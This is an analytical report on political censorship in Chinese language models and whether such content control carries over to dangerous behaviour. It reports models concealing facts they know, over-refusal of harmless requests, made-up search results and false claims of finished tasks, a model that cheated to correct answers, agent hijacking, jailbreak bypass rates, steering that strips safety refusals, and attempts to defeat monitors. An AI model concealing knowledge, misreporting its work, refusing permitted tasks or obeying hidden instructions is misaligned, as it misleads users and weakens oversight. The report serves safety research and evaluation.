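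The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Only DeepSeek Chat's difference was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.046, and Ko calculated it with an approximation that is unreliable for so few questions. DeepSeek Chat's results differed between the languages on four questions, always in favour of Chinese. If each could equally well have gone either way, the chance of all four going the same way is

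$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

or one in eight. MiniMax M2, another Chinese model, did slightly better in English. Ko also used Traditional characters, which are common in Taiwan, and the work of Ahmed and colleagues suggests that these lead a model towards less censored text.

The benchmark's results are clearer for Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1, which failed all ten questions in both languages, and for GPT-5.2, which passed all of them. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, so the score partly measures agreement with a disputed position. Qwen3 Max answered some questions by calling Taiwan an inalienable part of China. For others, including one about the date of Taiwan's National Day, the service returned an error.

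### Why these rates are not compliance scores

DeepSeek's 36 percent does not show that the model falls far short of the 95 percent refusal rate in the national standard, because the standard's rate applies only to questions that the developer has selected as ones the model should refuse. Pan and Xu asked about people, events and policies, and for many of these an official would accept an approved answer and might well prefer one. If 52 of their 145 questions belonged in a refusal bank and DeepSeek refused exactly those, it would score 36 percent in their study and 100 percent on the standard's test.

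The figures from Quelle and colleagues are closer to the standard's qualified rate, since both concern what the model writes. Even so, a model could write many forbidden posts and still pass. The eight risks in the standard's political group need at least 400 of the 2,000 content questions. Suppose DeepSeek V4 Pro gave forbidden answers to 41 percent of those 400, as it did with the claims critical of China, and to none of the other 1,600. Its qualified rate would be

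$$1 - \frac{0.41 \times 400}{2{,}000} = 91.8\%$$

which is above the minimum of 90 percent. GLM 5.2, at 92 percent, would fail with 81.6. This is only an illustration, because a developer's bank would contain easier questions, mostly in Chinese, and the CAC's own testers may be far less forgiving.

Researchers also mostly test the models through developer interfaces, whose filters can differ from the public app's. The German broadcaster DW asked the DeepSeek app about Taiwan and got a 662-word answer in English describing the island's own government and military. Seconds later the app deleted the answer and suggested talking about something else. A researcher who saw only the model's text would have recorded a full answer. Reporters Without Borders tested the public chatbots of DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba for *Controlling information in the age of AI* and found that all three kept strictly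 to official narratives, even though it had set the accounts' location to New York.

### Over-refusal

Chinese models usually write political posts when the claims are harmless. Both DeepSeek V4 models wrote the requested post 96 percent of the time, and GLM 5.2 did so 99 percent of the time. Some American models were more cautious by this measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the post 70 percent of the time, partly because it added advice about journalism ethics that the scoring treated as weakening the claim.

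Over-refusal appears on topics closer to the forbidden subjects. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall near Beijing, and it refused. They suspect the cause was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused some requests for mild political criticism that involved no organising. The same models could tell criticism from organising when the researchers asked them to classify the requests, so they were capable of applying a narrower restriction.

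In the CEIAS experiment, the restrictions also affected questions that had nothing to do with China. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 gave one sentence about Australia, then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. On sensitive topics in English, Kimi gave official Chinese statements instead of answers about a third of the time, and DeepSeek did so about a quarter of the time. The topic of a question mattered far more than the country. Kimi failed 69 percent of the time on questions about political opposition, whichever country they concerned, while all four models answered questions about food and geography normally.

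Taiwan was the exception. When the experimenter asked about its national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China.

The national standard's limit on over-refusal would apply to almost none of these answers, because responding to a question about Australia with a statement about Chinese foreign policy doesn't count as a refusal. The standard also has an entry on unhelpful answers, but it doesn't cover ordinary chatbots.

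## What models still know, and what happens once their weights are public

A chatbot that gives a false account of the Tiananmen protests may never have learned the true one, if its developer or the censors removed the facts from its training text. Or the facts may be in its weights, with post-training steering the model away from them. Users see the same answer either way. But control may not last in the second case, because the facts can come out on another run or after someone changes the model, whereas nobody can extract facts that a model doesn't contain.

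Repeating a question can show whether a model knows more than its usual answer suggests. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Alibaba's Qwen3 models about the treatment of the Uyghurs. The answers were usually false, but occasionally a model described government restrictions accurately and in detail. A model is unlikely to guess such details, so it must have learned them.

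### How much the Qwen models withhold

Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects that Chinese models tend to censor, such as the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, used 10 to adjust their methods, and tested on the other 90.

They also compiled a list of facts that a truthful answer could contain. They took 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, split them into single claims, dropped any claim that appeared fewer than three times, and had a Google model check the rest. This left more than 1,500 reference facts. For a question about symbols that people use to remember 4 June 1989, the facts included candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the picture of Tank Man.

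The main tests used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, each of which answered every question ten times. The smaller model's ordinary answers together revealed 26 percent of the reference facts. The researchers then trained it further on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to the censored subjects, and its answers revealed 73 percent. The extra training contained none of these facts, so the model must already have known them. The model may lack the remaining 27 percent, or it may know them but not have stated them in ten tries, so this kind of test can't show that a model lacks a fact.

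Nearly all the methods the researchers tried made the answers more truthful, though none removed every falsehood. Some seem to have worked by disrupting the concealment rather than encouraging honesty, since even ordinary chat examples unrelated to truthfulness helped. Two of the simplest methods also worked on three larger open models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. In ordinary use, all three had scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty on these questions.

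The researchers picked the questions that Qwen3-32B had answered worst, so those low scores don't measure how often the models give false answers about Chinese politics. They also preferred questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers to questions that the model always refused. This favoured subjects the model knew about, so the study also doesn't measure what share of all censored subjects the models know about.

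Two other experiments support the idea that post-training, more than missing knowledge, separates these models from others. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 before and after post-training. The researchers trained the earlier version to reproduce the later version's internal activity on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects, but it failed on sensitive Chinese politics more than on any other group of topics. The same procedure with two versions of Meta's Llama 2 produced no such gap. So Qwen's post-training had a distinct effect on how the model processes these subjects, though we can't tell from the experiment what the developers intended.

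*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that several models gave very different answers even though their internal activity showed that they had detected the same political content. Changing the language of the question could change the answer without changing whether the model detected the subject. This is weaker evidence of what models know, since a model can recognise Tiananmen as a sensitive subject without having learned much about what happened there.

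### How well the models identify their own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also gave each Qwen model its own earlier answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether they were accurate. The Qwen models judged accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini, which was a demanding comparison because the reference facts had come from GPT-4.1-mini.

But the wording of the request mattered. When the researchers asked the smaller Qwen model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it reported errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones. They also left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, so a detector would probably do worse on the half-truths common in soft censorship.

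A model's later judgement that its answer was false doesn't prove that it used the same information when writing the answer, since people can also spot an honest mistake when they reread their own work. The researchers therefore also tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on statements about unrelated subjects, each presented once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. They then applied the probes to the censored answers. The probes did nearly as well as asking the model to judge the answers on the smaller model, but worse on Qwen3-32B. The results suggest that the models' internal activity distinguishes true from false on these subjects even when their answers don't.

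### Why safety researchers study censored models

Developers want to know when a model's answer contradicts information the model has. Casademunt and colleagues mention an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that made up search results, which the user couldn't check. OpenAI's o3 claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't done.

To test a lie detector for AI models, researchers need false answers and good evidence that the model had learned the correct ones. Until now they have mostly used models they trained to lie or keep a secret. Deception may be easier to detect in these models than in commercial ones, for example because a secret added in a single round of training may sit in one small part of the network. Chinese companies, for their own reasons, trained models at commercial scale to conceal political facts and then published the weights, so researchers can study a real case.

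The choice of test models evidently affects the results. One prompting method had exposed secrets in models built to hide them, but it made Qwen's answers less honest. Sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into more readable parts, had helped uncover hidden objectives in purpose-built models, but Casademunt and colleagues got little from them here. Tests on purpose-built models alone would have overstated how well both methods work.

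Political censorship is still a fairly easy kind of concealment to study, because the researchers knew which subjects to ask about and could look up the truth. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built an automated search that starts without a list of subjects and looks for topics a model refuses to discuss. On Tulu 3, a model whose safety training data are public, the search found about 30 of the 36 topics that the developers had trained it to refuse. It also found a range of political topics that a DeepSeek model refused to discuss. When the researchers asked that model directly for its forbidden topics, it listed crime, self-harm and similar subjects but left out the political ones.

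### What remains when a model runs locally

Running a model on one's own computer removes the company's external filters but leaves its post-training in place. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied how much censorship then remains in DeepSeek-R1. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, and removed any that one of three American models treated as unsafe. Counting refusals of harmful prompts as Chinese censorship would have greatly exaggerated it. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had refused about 83 percent of an existing set of 1,156 "sensitive" prompts about China, many of which would have been harmful whatever country they concerned.

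Only 2.7 percent of R1's censored replies were refusals. The rest were stock statements in favour of China, such as the claim that Taiwan has belonged to it since ancient times. In both kinds of reply, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes out before answering.

The collection includes only prompts that R1 censored, so Naseh and colleagues also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects, and more than 90 percent of the questions on 86 of them. Someone who downloads the weights to avoid DeepSeek's filters would therefore still encounter a lot of censorship.

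The restrictions were less complete in languages that probably mattered less to the developers. The original prompts led to censored answers 99.6 percent of the time when translated into Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored only 13 percent of the English prompts. Some of this difference arises because the researchers had chosen prompts on which R1 failed.

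### Whether the restrictions pass to distilled models

Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the answers of another. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to make six distilled versions of R1, four based on Qwen models and two on Llama. Naseh and colleagues found that these six censored only 0.15 to 0.30 percent of the 10,030 prompts, or roughly 15 to 30 prompts each, which suggests that censorship does not pass easily from model to model.

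Casademunt and colleagues similarly found that the larger Llama-based model gave false answers much less often than R1 itself, so they decided against using it in their tests. They suggest this may be because the underlying Llama model was uncensored. The distillation data may also explain it, since the data dealt largely with logic, reasoning and code and probably included few political answers to copy.

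However, censorship passes on very easily if someone includes it. Naseh and colleagues took a set of 1,000 distillation examples and added just 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model they trained on this mixture censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores on tests of mathematics and science changed little:

| Added censored answers | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science | Other maths (MATH 500) |
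|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| 30 | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

The censorship also spread to Chinese subjects other than Taiwan, and the model began to skip its reasoning on some unrelated science questions. So a developer can install a restriction with very few examples, but it is harder to limit the restriction to the intended subject.

The evidence is mixed on whether DeepSeek's own distilled models are nearly free of censorship. Rager and colleagues found hidden political refusals in the same Llama-based DeepSeek model that Casademunt and colleagues had set aside. It refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, the COVID-19 pandemic and several other subjects, while the original Llama model answered them. Qiu and colleagues also cite earlier work that found far more censorship in the Qwen-based versions than they themselves found in R1.

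These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The automated search looks for refused subjects and counts a subject as refused if at least half of a handful of requests fail. It can show that political refusals exist, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter them. Naseh and colleagues counted only refusals and stock replies, so a reasoned answer that left out the main facts would have counted as uncensored. The distilled models probably kept R1's restrictions on a few subjects, most clearly Tiananmen, and lost most of the others.

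### What modification removes and what it costs

Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them, or change how the model runs. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reviews several attempts to do this with R1 and calls R1's political censorship a "partly editable" part of what the model learned. The best-known result is R1 1776, a version that the American search company Perplexity trained further to remove the restrictions. Naseh and colleagues tested it on their 10,030 prompts and found no censored replies.

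But a model that answers a prompt doesn't necessarily answer it well. The researchers also got the original R1 to answer about 98 percent of the prompts without changing its weights. GPT-4.1 compared the original R1's answers with those of Perplexity's model and rated the original more accurate 58 percent of the time. In one case, Perplexity's model wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

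Perplexity's changes were also fragile in a smaller, Llama-based version of R1 1776. At full precision, this model refused none of the political subjects that Rager and colleagues tested. After compression to 8-bit numbers, which makes a model cheaper to run, it refused ten groups of them. Perplexity had tested the full-precision model but was running the compressed one in its commercial service. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The old restrictions had evidently survived in the weights without showing up in the company's tests. A developer that adds a safeguard faces the same difficulty, because a routine engineering step can undo behaviour the developer has already checked.

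*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), a study by the company Multiverse Computing, has the clearest figures on how reducing refusals affects a model's test scores. The researchers altered the internal activity of three Qwen3 models as the models ran, without retraining them. The table shows refusal rates and test scores before and after the change.

| | 80-billion-parameter model | 4-billion, with reasoning | 4-billion, without reasoning |
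|---|---|---|---|
| Refused sensitive questions about China | 92% → 24% | 81% → 35% | 89% → 33% |
| Refused harmful requests | 99% → 99% | 98% → 78% | 99% → 55% |
| School mathematics | 97% → 96% | 95% → 95% | 93% → 94% |
| Programming | 96% → 94% | 87% → 87% | 74% → 73% |
| Philosophy | 73% → 70% | 55% → 57% | 59% → 59% |
| Engineering | 77% → 68% | 67% → 66% | 62% → 61% |

García-Ferrero and colleagues consider a refusal rate of 30 to 40 percent reasonable on their political questions, since answering some of them would mean helping with insurrection or other serious crimes. By that standard, all three models lost their political restrictions. Their abilities declined only slightly except in engineering, where the large model's score fell nine points.

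The loss of other safeguards was more serious. After the change, the smallest model without reasoning refused only 55 of 100 harmful requests. The researchers think a large model represents political and safety refusals separately, while a small one represents them in much the same way, so weakening one weakens the other. That is plausible, but the large model's 99 percent refusal rate for harmful requests was the best result among eight variants of the method. With the other seven, it refused between 81 and 92 percent. Somebody who cared only about removing political restrictions might well use a worse variant and never check its effect on safety refusals.

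The same technique can also add restrictions. The researchers raised the large model's refusal rate on questions about world politics from 25 to 72 percent, while refusals on general questions rose only modestly. When they pushed for 100 percent, the model also refused most general questions, a familiar problem called over-refusal. Outsiders can therefore use open weights to tighten a developer's controls as well as loosen them.

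Like most work on the subject, this study counted refusals and didn't check whether the new answers were true. Modification also can't restore facts that the training data never contained. But García-Ferrero and colleagues found that even the model that had refused 92 percent of the questions could discuss these subjects from several viewpoints. They take this as a sign that it is extremely hard to remove a subject completely from modern training data. This is probably the most important weakness of open release for a censor, because once the weights are public, a restriction that depends on withholding information lasts only until somebody removes it.

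### The official response to open release

Chinese content rules don't cover every use of a model. The national standard's rules for phones and other devices depend on contact with the provider, and the Interim Measures place no duties on a foreign company that offers a modified DeepSeek model to foreign users.

In 2026 the government began to control how AI models leave the country, though for other reasons. Officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to advanced models since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China.

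On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that China bans or restricts from export. Their announcement invited comments until 15 November. It also required companies to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, and to keep doing so until the revised list takes effect. A company has to register if it sells such a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control.

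Six days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed open releases and overseas licensing. Yicai's *DeepSeek and MiniMax Have Completed Open-Source Release and Overseas Licensing* (2026) carried the post. Some English-language coverage, including AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), described this as state approval, but the Chinese text makes the weaker claim that the companies completed registration formalities. This also wasn't their first access to foreign users. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models.

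The Ministry of Commerce also explained how the proposed rules would treat different ways of reaching foreign users, in answers that Xinhua reported:

| Way of reaching foreign users | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or lightweight version on a user's device | outside the rules for exporting models |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | outside the rules |
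| New open release of restricted AI technology | automatic licence or similar easing |
| Restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | automatic licence or similar easing possible |
| Other local deployment of a restricted model abroad | subject to export control |

The ministry's spokesperson cited security, misuse and keeping AI under human control, but not political content. The spokesperson gave the example of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, which attackers could use against critical infrastructure. The registration form mainly covers the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value, none of which concerns how a model answers questions about Taiwan.

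The proposed bans have similar aims. They cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A ban on exporting models trained on sensitive data would protect secrets, and it would apply even if a model gave only approved answers.

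Officials may think the filing process already deals with content, or they may care less about what foreigners read than what people in China read. They also have commercial and diplomatic reasons to let Chinese models spread. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the CCTV-linked account said companies could continue their commercial work "as usual". Whatever the reason, the state has accepted open releases even though others can weaken the political restrictions in the weights.

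The point of release would matter much more for a model with dangerous abilities, because nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them. Under the registration system, the government learns of an export in advance, which could let it intervene. But the ministry says that automatic licences, including those for open releases, would be issued essentially as soon as a company applies. The proposed system therefore leaves officials little time to examine a restricted model before its weights become public.

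## Whether political content control carries over to dangerous behaviour

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced its model GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks. The company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By then Chinese developers had spent three years learning to keep chatbots away from forbidden political subjects. That experience does not necessarily mean that they could keep a model from helping hackers in the same way, or that other countries could copy the method.

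Spelled out, the inference is:

1. A state can make companies test their models and correct them.
2. The tests measure the behaviour that matters.
3. Methods that work on what a model says also work on what it does.
4. The remaining errors are few enough to tolerate.
5. A model behaves in use as it does in tests.
6. Therefore, a state can keep AI from behaving dangerously.

Dangerous behaviour includes misuse, where a person gets a model to help with a task such as a cyberattack, and loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. The Chinese case is good evidence that a state can make companies test and correct their models, and some evidence that methods for controlling what models say also work for controlling what they do. The other premises hold up fairly well for political speech but badly for dangerous behaviour.

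### Making companies test and correct their models

The filing process already forces companies to correct their models' political answers, and the same procedure could be applied to questions on any subject. The CAC could add questions about malware without any new law, and Chinese ministries have begun to treat hacking ability as something to control. Their October export proposal would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

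So far, though, Z.ai seems to have made the main decisions about its models' hacking abilities itself. It published no results on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It was more careful with the next model, GLM-5.3, and gave trusted partners access first. It said that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of the weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab doing so, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). In November, staff of Z.ai and Concordia AI published a joint guide to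 managing such risks, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

Z.ai also has a commercial reason to resist limits on its models' hacking ability. A chatbot that won't discuss Tiananmen loses few customers in China, but hacking skill is part of what Z.ai sells. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for weaknesses, alongside GLM-5.3, the model it runs on. Attackers can use the same skill to find weaknesses in other people's programs.

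Commercial resistance probably wouldn't stop a determined regulator. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent gave up user-designed characters when the rules on humanlike AI arrived, even though those products were popular too. The premise therefore holds for services that a company runs itself, but it is much weaker for open weights, because a regulator can't correct the copies that other people have downloaded.

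### What the tests measure

Tests for forbidden political content are more direct than tests for dangerous behaviour. An official who types a political question and reads a forbidden answer has seen the violation itself. The harm from an answer about malware depends on what somebody does with it, and a harmless-looking request may be one step in an attack.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, ran into this problem with GLM-5.2. Its staff wrote 30 requests for help with offensive hacking, each clearly stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI then gave it from ExploitBench, a test in which a model receives a browser component with a known flaw and tries to build a working attack on it.

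A developer who tested the model only with questions would have concluded that it was fairly safe. CAISI explains that the exploit tasks were not framed as openly malicious. Real attackers can also leave out malicious framing, and many security staff have good reasons to ask for the same work.

Better tests such as ExploitBench seem to be part of what regulators need, but they take more work than political tests. A person can judge a political answer in a minute, whereas an exploit test needs vulnerable software and an isolated computer, and the model may exchange hundreds of messages with that computer. The national standard's pass marks cover only questions and answers.

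### The American and Chinese evaluations

CAISI began testing Chinese models in 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the results in September 2025. The table lists them alongside two evaluations from July 2026, the second of which CAISI carried out with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

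| Models | Malicious requests | Agent hijacking | Chinese state narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | R1-0528 answered 94% when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models | agents on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as US ones to follow malicious instructions | four times as many inaccurate or misleading narratives as US models |
| GLM-5.2 | refused most questions but none of 10 exploit tasks | no public attack succeeded | not covered |
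| Kimi K3 | safeguards did not prevent exploit work or simulated attacks | not covered | not covered |

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website, to divert the agent from its user's task. In a simulation, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details. According to iHLS, the narrative test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, and DeepSeek's answers followed the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) line in both English and Chinese. CAISI also compared Kimi K2 Thinking with other models on a "CCP alignment score".

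CAISI has an interest in the outcome because its duties include helping to secure American leadership in AI. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the DeepSeek results as showing that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's choice of comparisons therefore deserves more scrutiny than its calculations.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without added filters, but it tested the American models with the protections that the public gets. It also ran DeepSeek's weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. DeepSeek's own tests found R1 similarly weak against jailbreaks without its filter but well protected with it, so CAISI's 94 percent figure is believable for a downloaded model but would be a poor guide to DeepSeek's app.

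CAISI has also published results that favour a Chinese developer. It tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 through emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models, though not as long as the closed American ones. GLM-5.2 did worse on biology, answering sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

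*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in July 2025 by the state-backed Chinese institute Shanghai AI Lab, had reached a less alarming conclusion. It covers seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication, and AI systems that scheme or collude. For each danger, the researchers set a yellow line, an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and a red line, beyond which a developer should suspend the model's development or use. No model crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and for strategic deception and scheming, but some reasoning models crossed it.

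This doesn't contradict CAISI's findings on DeepSeek two months later. Shanghai AI Lab asked whether models had reached an intolerable level of danger, while CAISI asked how Chinese models compared with American ones. A model can obey almost any malicious request and still be too weak to cause a catastrophe. That is less reassuring now, because models have improved a lot since mid-2025. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by September 2026 CAISI had judged GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

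### From speech to actions

There is a good technical argument that control over speech should help with dangerous requests. Casademunt and colleagues observe that Chinese models' refusals on censored subjects resemble their refusals of harmful instructions. To get censored models to answer, they tried suppressing a pattern of internal activity found by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. They suggest that this may make the model treat every question as harmless. If political and safety refusals share some internal mechanisms, practice at installing one kind should help a developer install the other. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking also suggests that developers can make a model's actions more reliable, though CAISI doesn't explain how Z.ai achieved this resistance.

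In practice, a model can be well controlled on political content and poorly controlled on dangerous requests, or the other way round. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models kept closely to official narratives but complied with nearly all malicious requests when jailbroken. GLM-5.2 did roughly the opposite, refusing most malicious questions about hacking but writing nearly all the posts critical of China that Quelle and colleagues requested in English. Two developers are too few to establish a pattern.

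Kimi K3 is an even clearer example. Its developer, Moonshot, ran a filter that blocked many of the same requests for critical posts. Yet the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations when the British and American institutes tested it. One exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The political filter and the cyber safeguards may have been tested through different services, so the comparison isn't exact. The most likely explanation is still that Moonshot built the filter that Chinese law required and had less reason to build safeguards against cyberattacks.

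That explanation is somewhat hopeful, because a law could also require a filter for dangerous actions. But that filter is harder to build. The name of a banned movement is a fairly good sign that a conversation is about a banned subject, while the commands used in a cyberattack are often ones that system administrators use every day.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) shows the effects of defences that still rely on words. It tested agents trained in two ways to resist hidden instructions. Agents trained with StruQ refused 70 to 71 percent of harmless samples that contained trigger words. One agent refused documentation about how to "ignore" differences in spacing between two files, and an instruction to "override" a default time limit. Agents trained with SecAlign refused only 3 to 7 percent of such samples in ordinary contexts, but 45 to 65 percent when the text was also about security. Keyword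 filters have long had the same fault, but it does more harm in an agent, which may need hundreds of correct steps to finish a job.

Political restrictions can also disrupt an agent's work without explanation. In a transcript in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent is summarising research on DeepSeek's censorship when its reply breaks off with "An unknown error occurred". The message gives no cause, though the subject makes it reasonable to suspect a political filter. A person can see that the answer is incomplete, but a program waiting for the agent's output might not detect the failure.

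A better approach is to monitor a whole series of actions and judge where it is heading. Z.ai says it monitors GLM-5.3's work, and American companies also use internal monitors. UK AISI has been trying to defeat some of these monitors and reports that some problems remain unsolved. Like filters, monitors are not included when somebody downloads a model, so only Z.ai's training to reject malicious tasks comes with GLM-5.3's weights.

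That training seems to be weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues at the American company Anthropic used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for limiting access to such models, so its comparison needs caution. But the security company Irregular independently gave GLM-5.3 13 attack scenarios, and the model refused none of them. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, it completed three of them at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

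### Whether political training makes code less secure

Content control might even create dangerous behaviour. The American security company CrowdStrike tested this in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) by asking DeepSeek-R1 to write code for customers the Chinese government might dislike. The researchers combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 short descriptions of the customer, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by the Falun Gong", and sent every combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. They ran R1's published weights directly, so no company filter could affect the result. Another AI model graded the code for security flaws. On a sample of 85 answers, it identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy, judged against a human's scores.

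R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt contained no trigger words, and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code, though all these details were irrelevant to the task. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 sometimes refused after planning the whole solution in its reasoning.

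CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage anyone. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. If political training taught R1 to associate "Uyghurs" with something bad, the word might bring out generally worse behaviour, including careless code. CrowdStrike didn't examine DeepSeek's training.

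The gap between 27.2 percent and the baseline could be due to chance. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each customer description, so 27.2 percent is 68 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time in a single comparison. CrowdStrike made about 120 comparisons, so chance alone could produce a few gaps this large. But chance wouldn't explain why the significant results fell on subjects that Chinese censors care about. CrowdStrike also reports that a smaller distilled version of R1 showed the same biases, often more strongly.

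An attempt to repeat the study failed. A researcher who posts as gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four tests:

- 20 tasks run five times for each of two triggers and a neutral control, with an AI model grading the code from 1 to 5
- the same design with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws
- general programming problems, to see whether R1's ability declined
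- 282 samples per condition from an existing security benchmark, graded by software that analyses the code

None showed a noticeable difference. In the programming problems, R1 began refusing only when the prompt described the customer as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

These tests could easily have missed a real effect. A study with 100 answers per condition would detect a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent only about 28 percent of the time, and one with 282 about 64 percent of the time. In one test the grader also marked 85 percent of R1's ordinary code as vulnerable, which left little room for that rate to rise. The replicator acknowledged having no security background, and CrowdStrike hadn't published all the details of its design. The effect remains unproven, and settling the question would take a larger replication with CrowdStrike's own tasks.

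### How many errors are tolerable

A censor can tolerate the national standard's 90 percent pass mark because most forbidden answers reach only one person, the service can often delete them within seconds, and the company can correct the model before many others ask the same question. But deleting an answer doesn't help if someone has already used it to shut down a hospital's computers or make a pathogen.

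A regulator might therefore demand a perfect score, but even that proves less than one would expect. Suppose a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure. The highest failure rate *p* that the tests can't rule out with 95 percent confidence is the solution to

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For 1,000 tests this gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

or about 0.3 percent. The model could still fail once in every 334 uses, which is about 3,000 failures in a million. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, a tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

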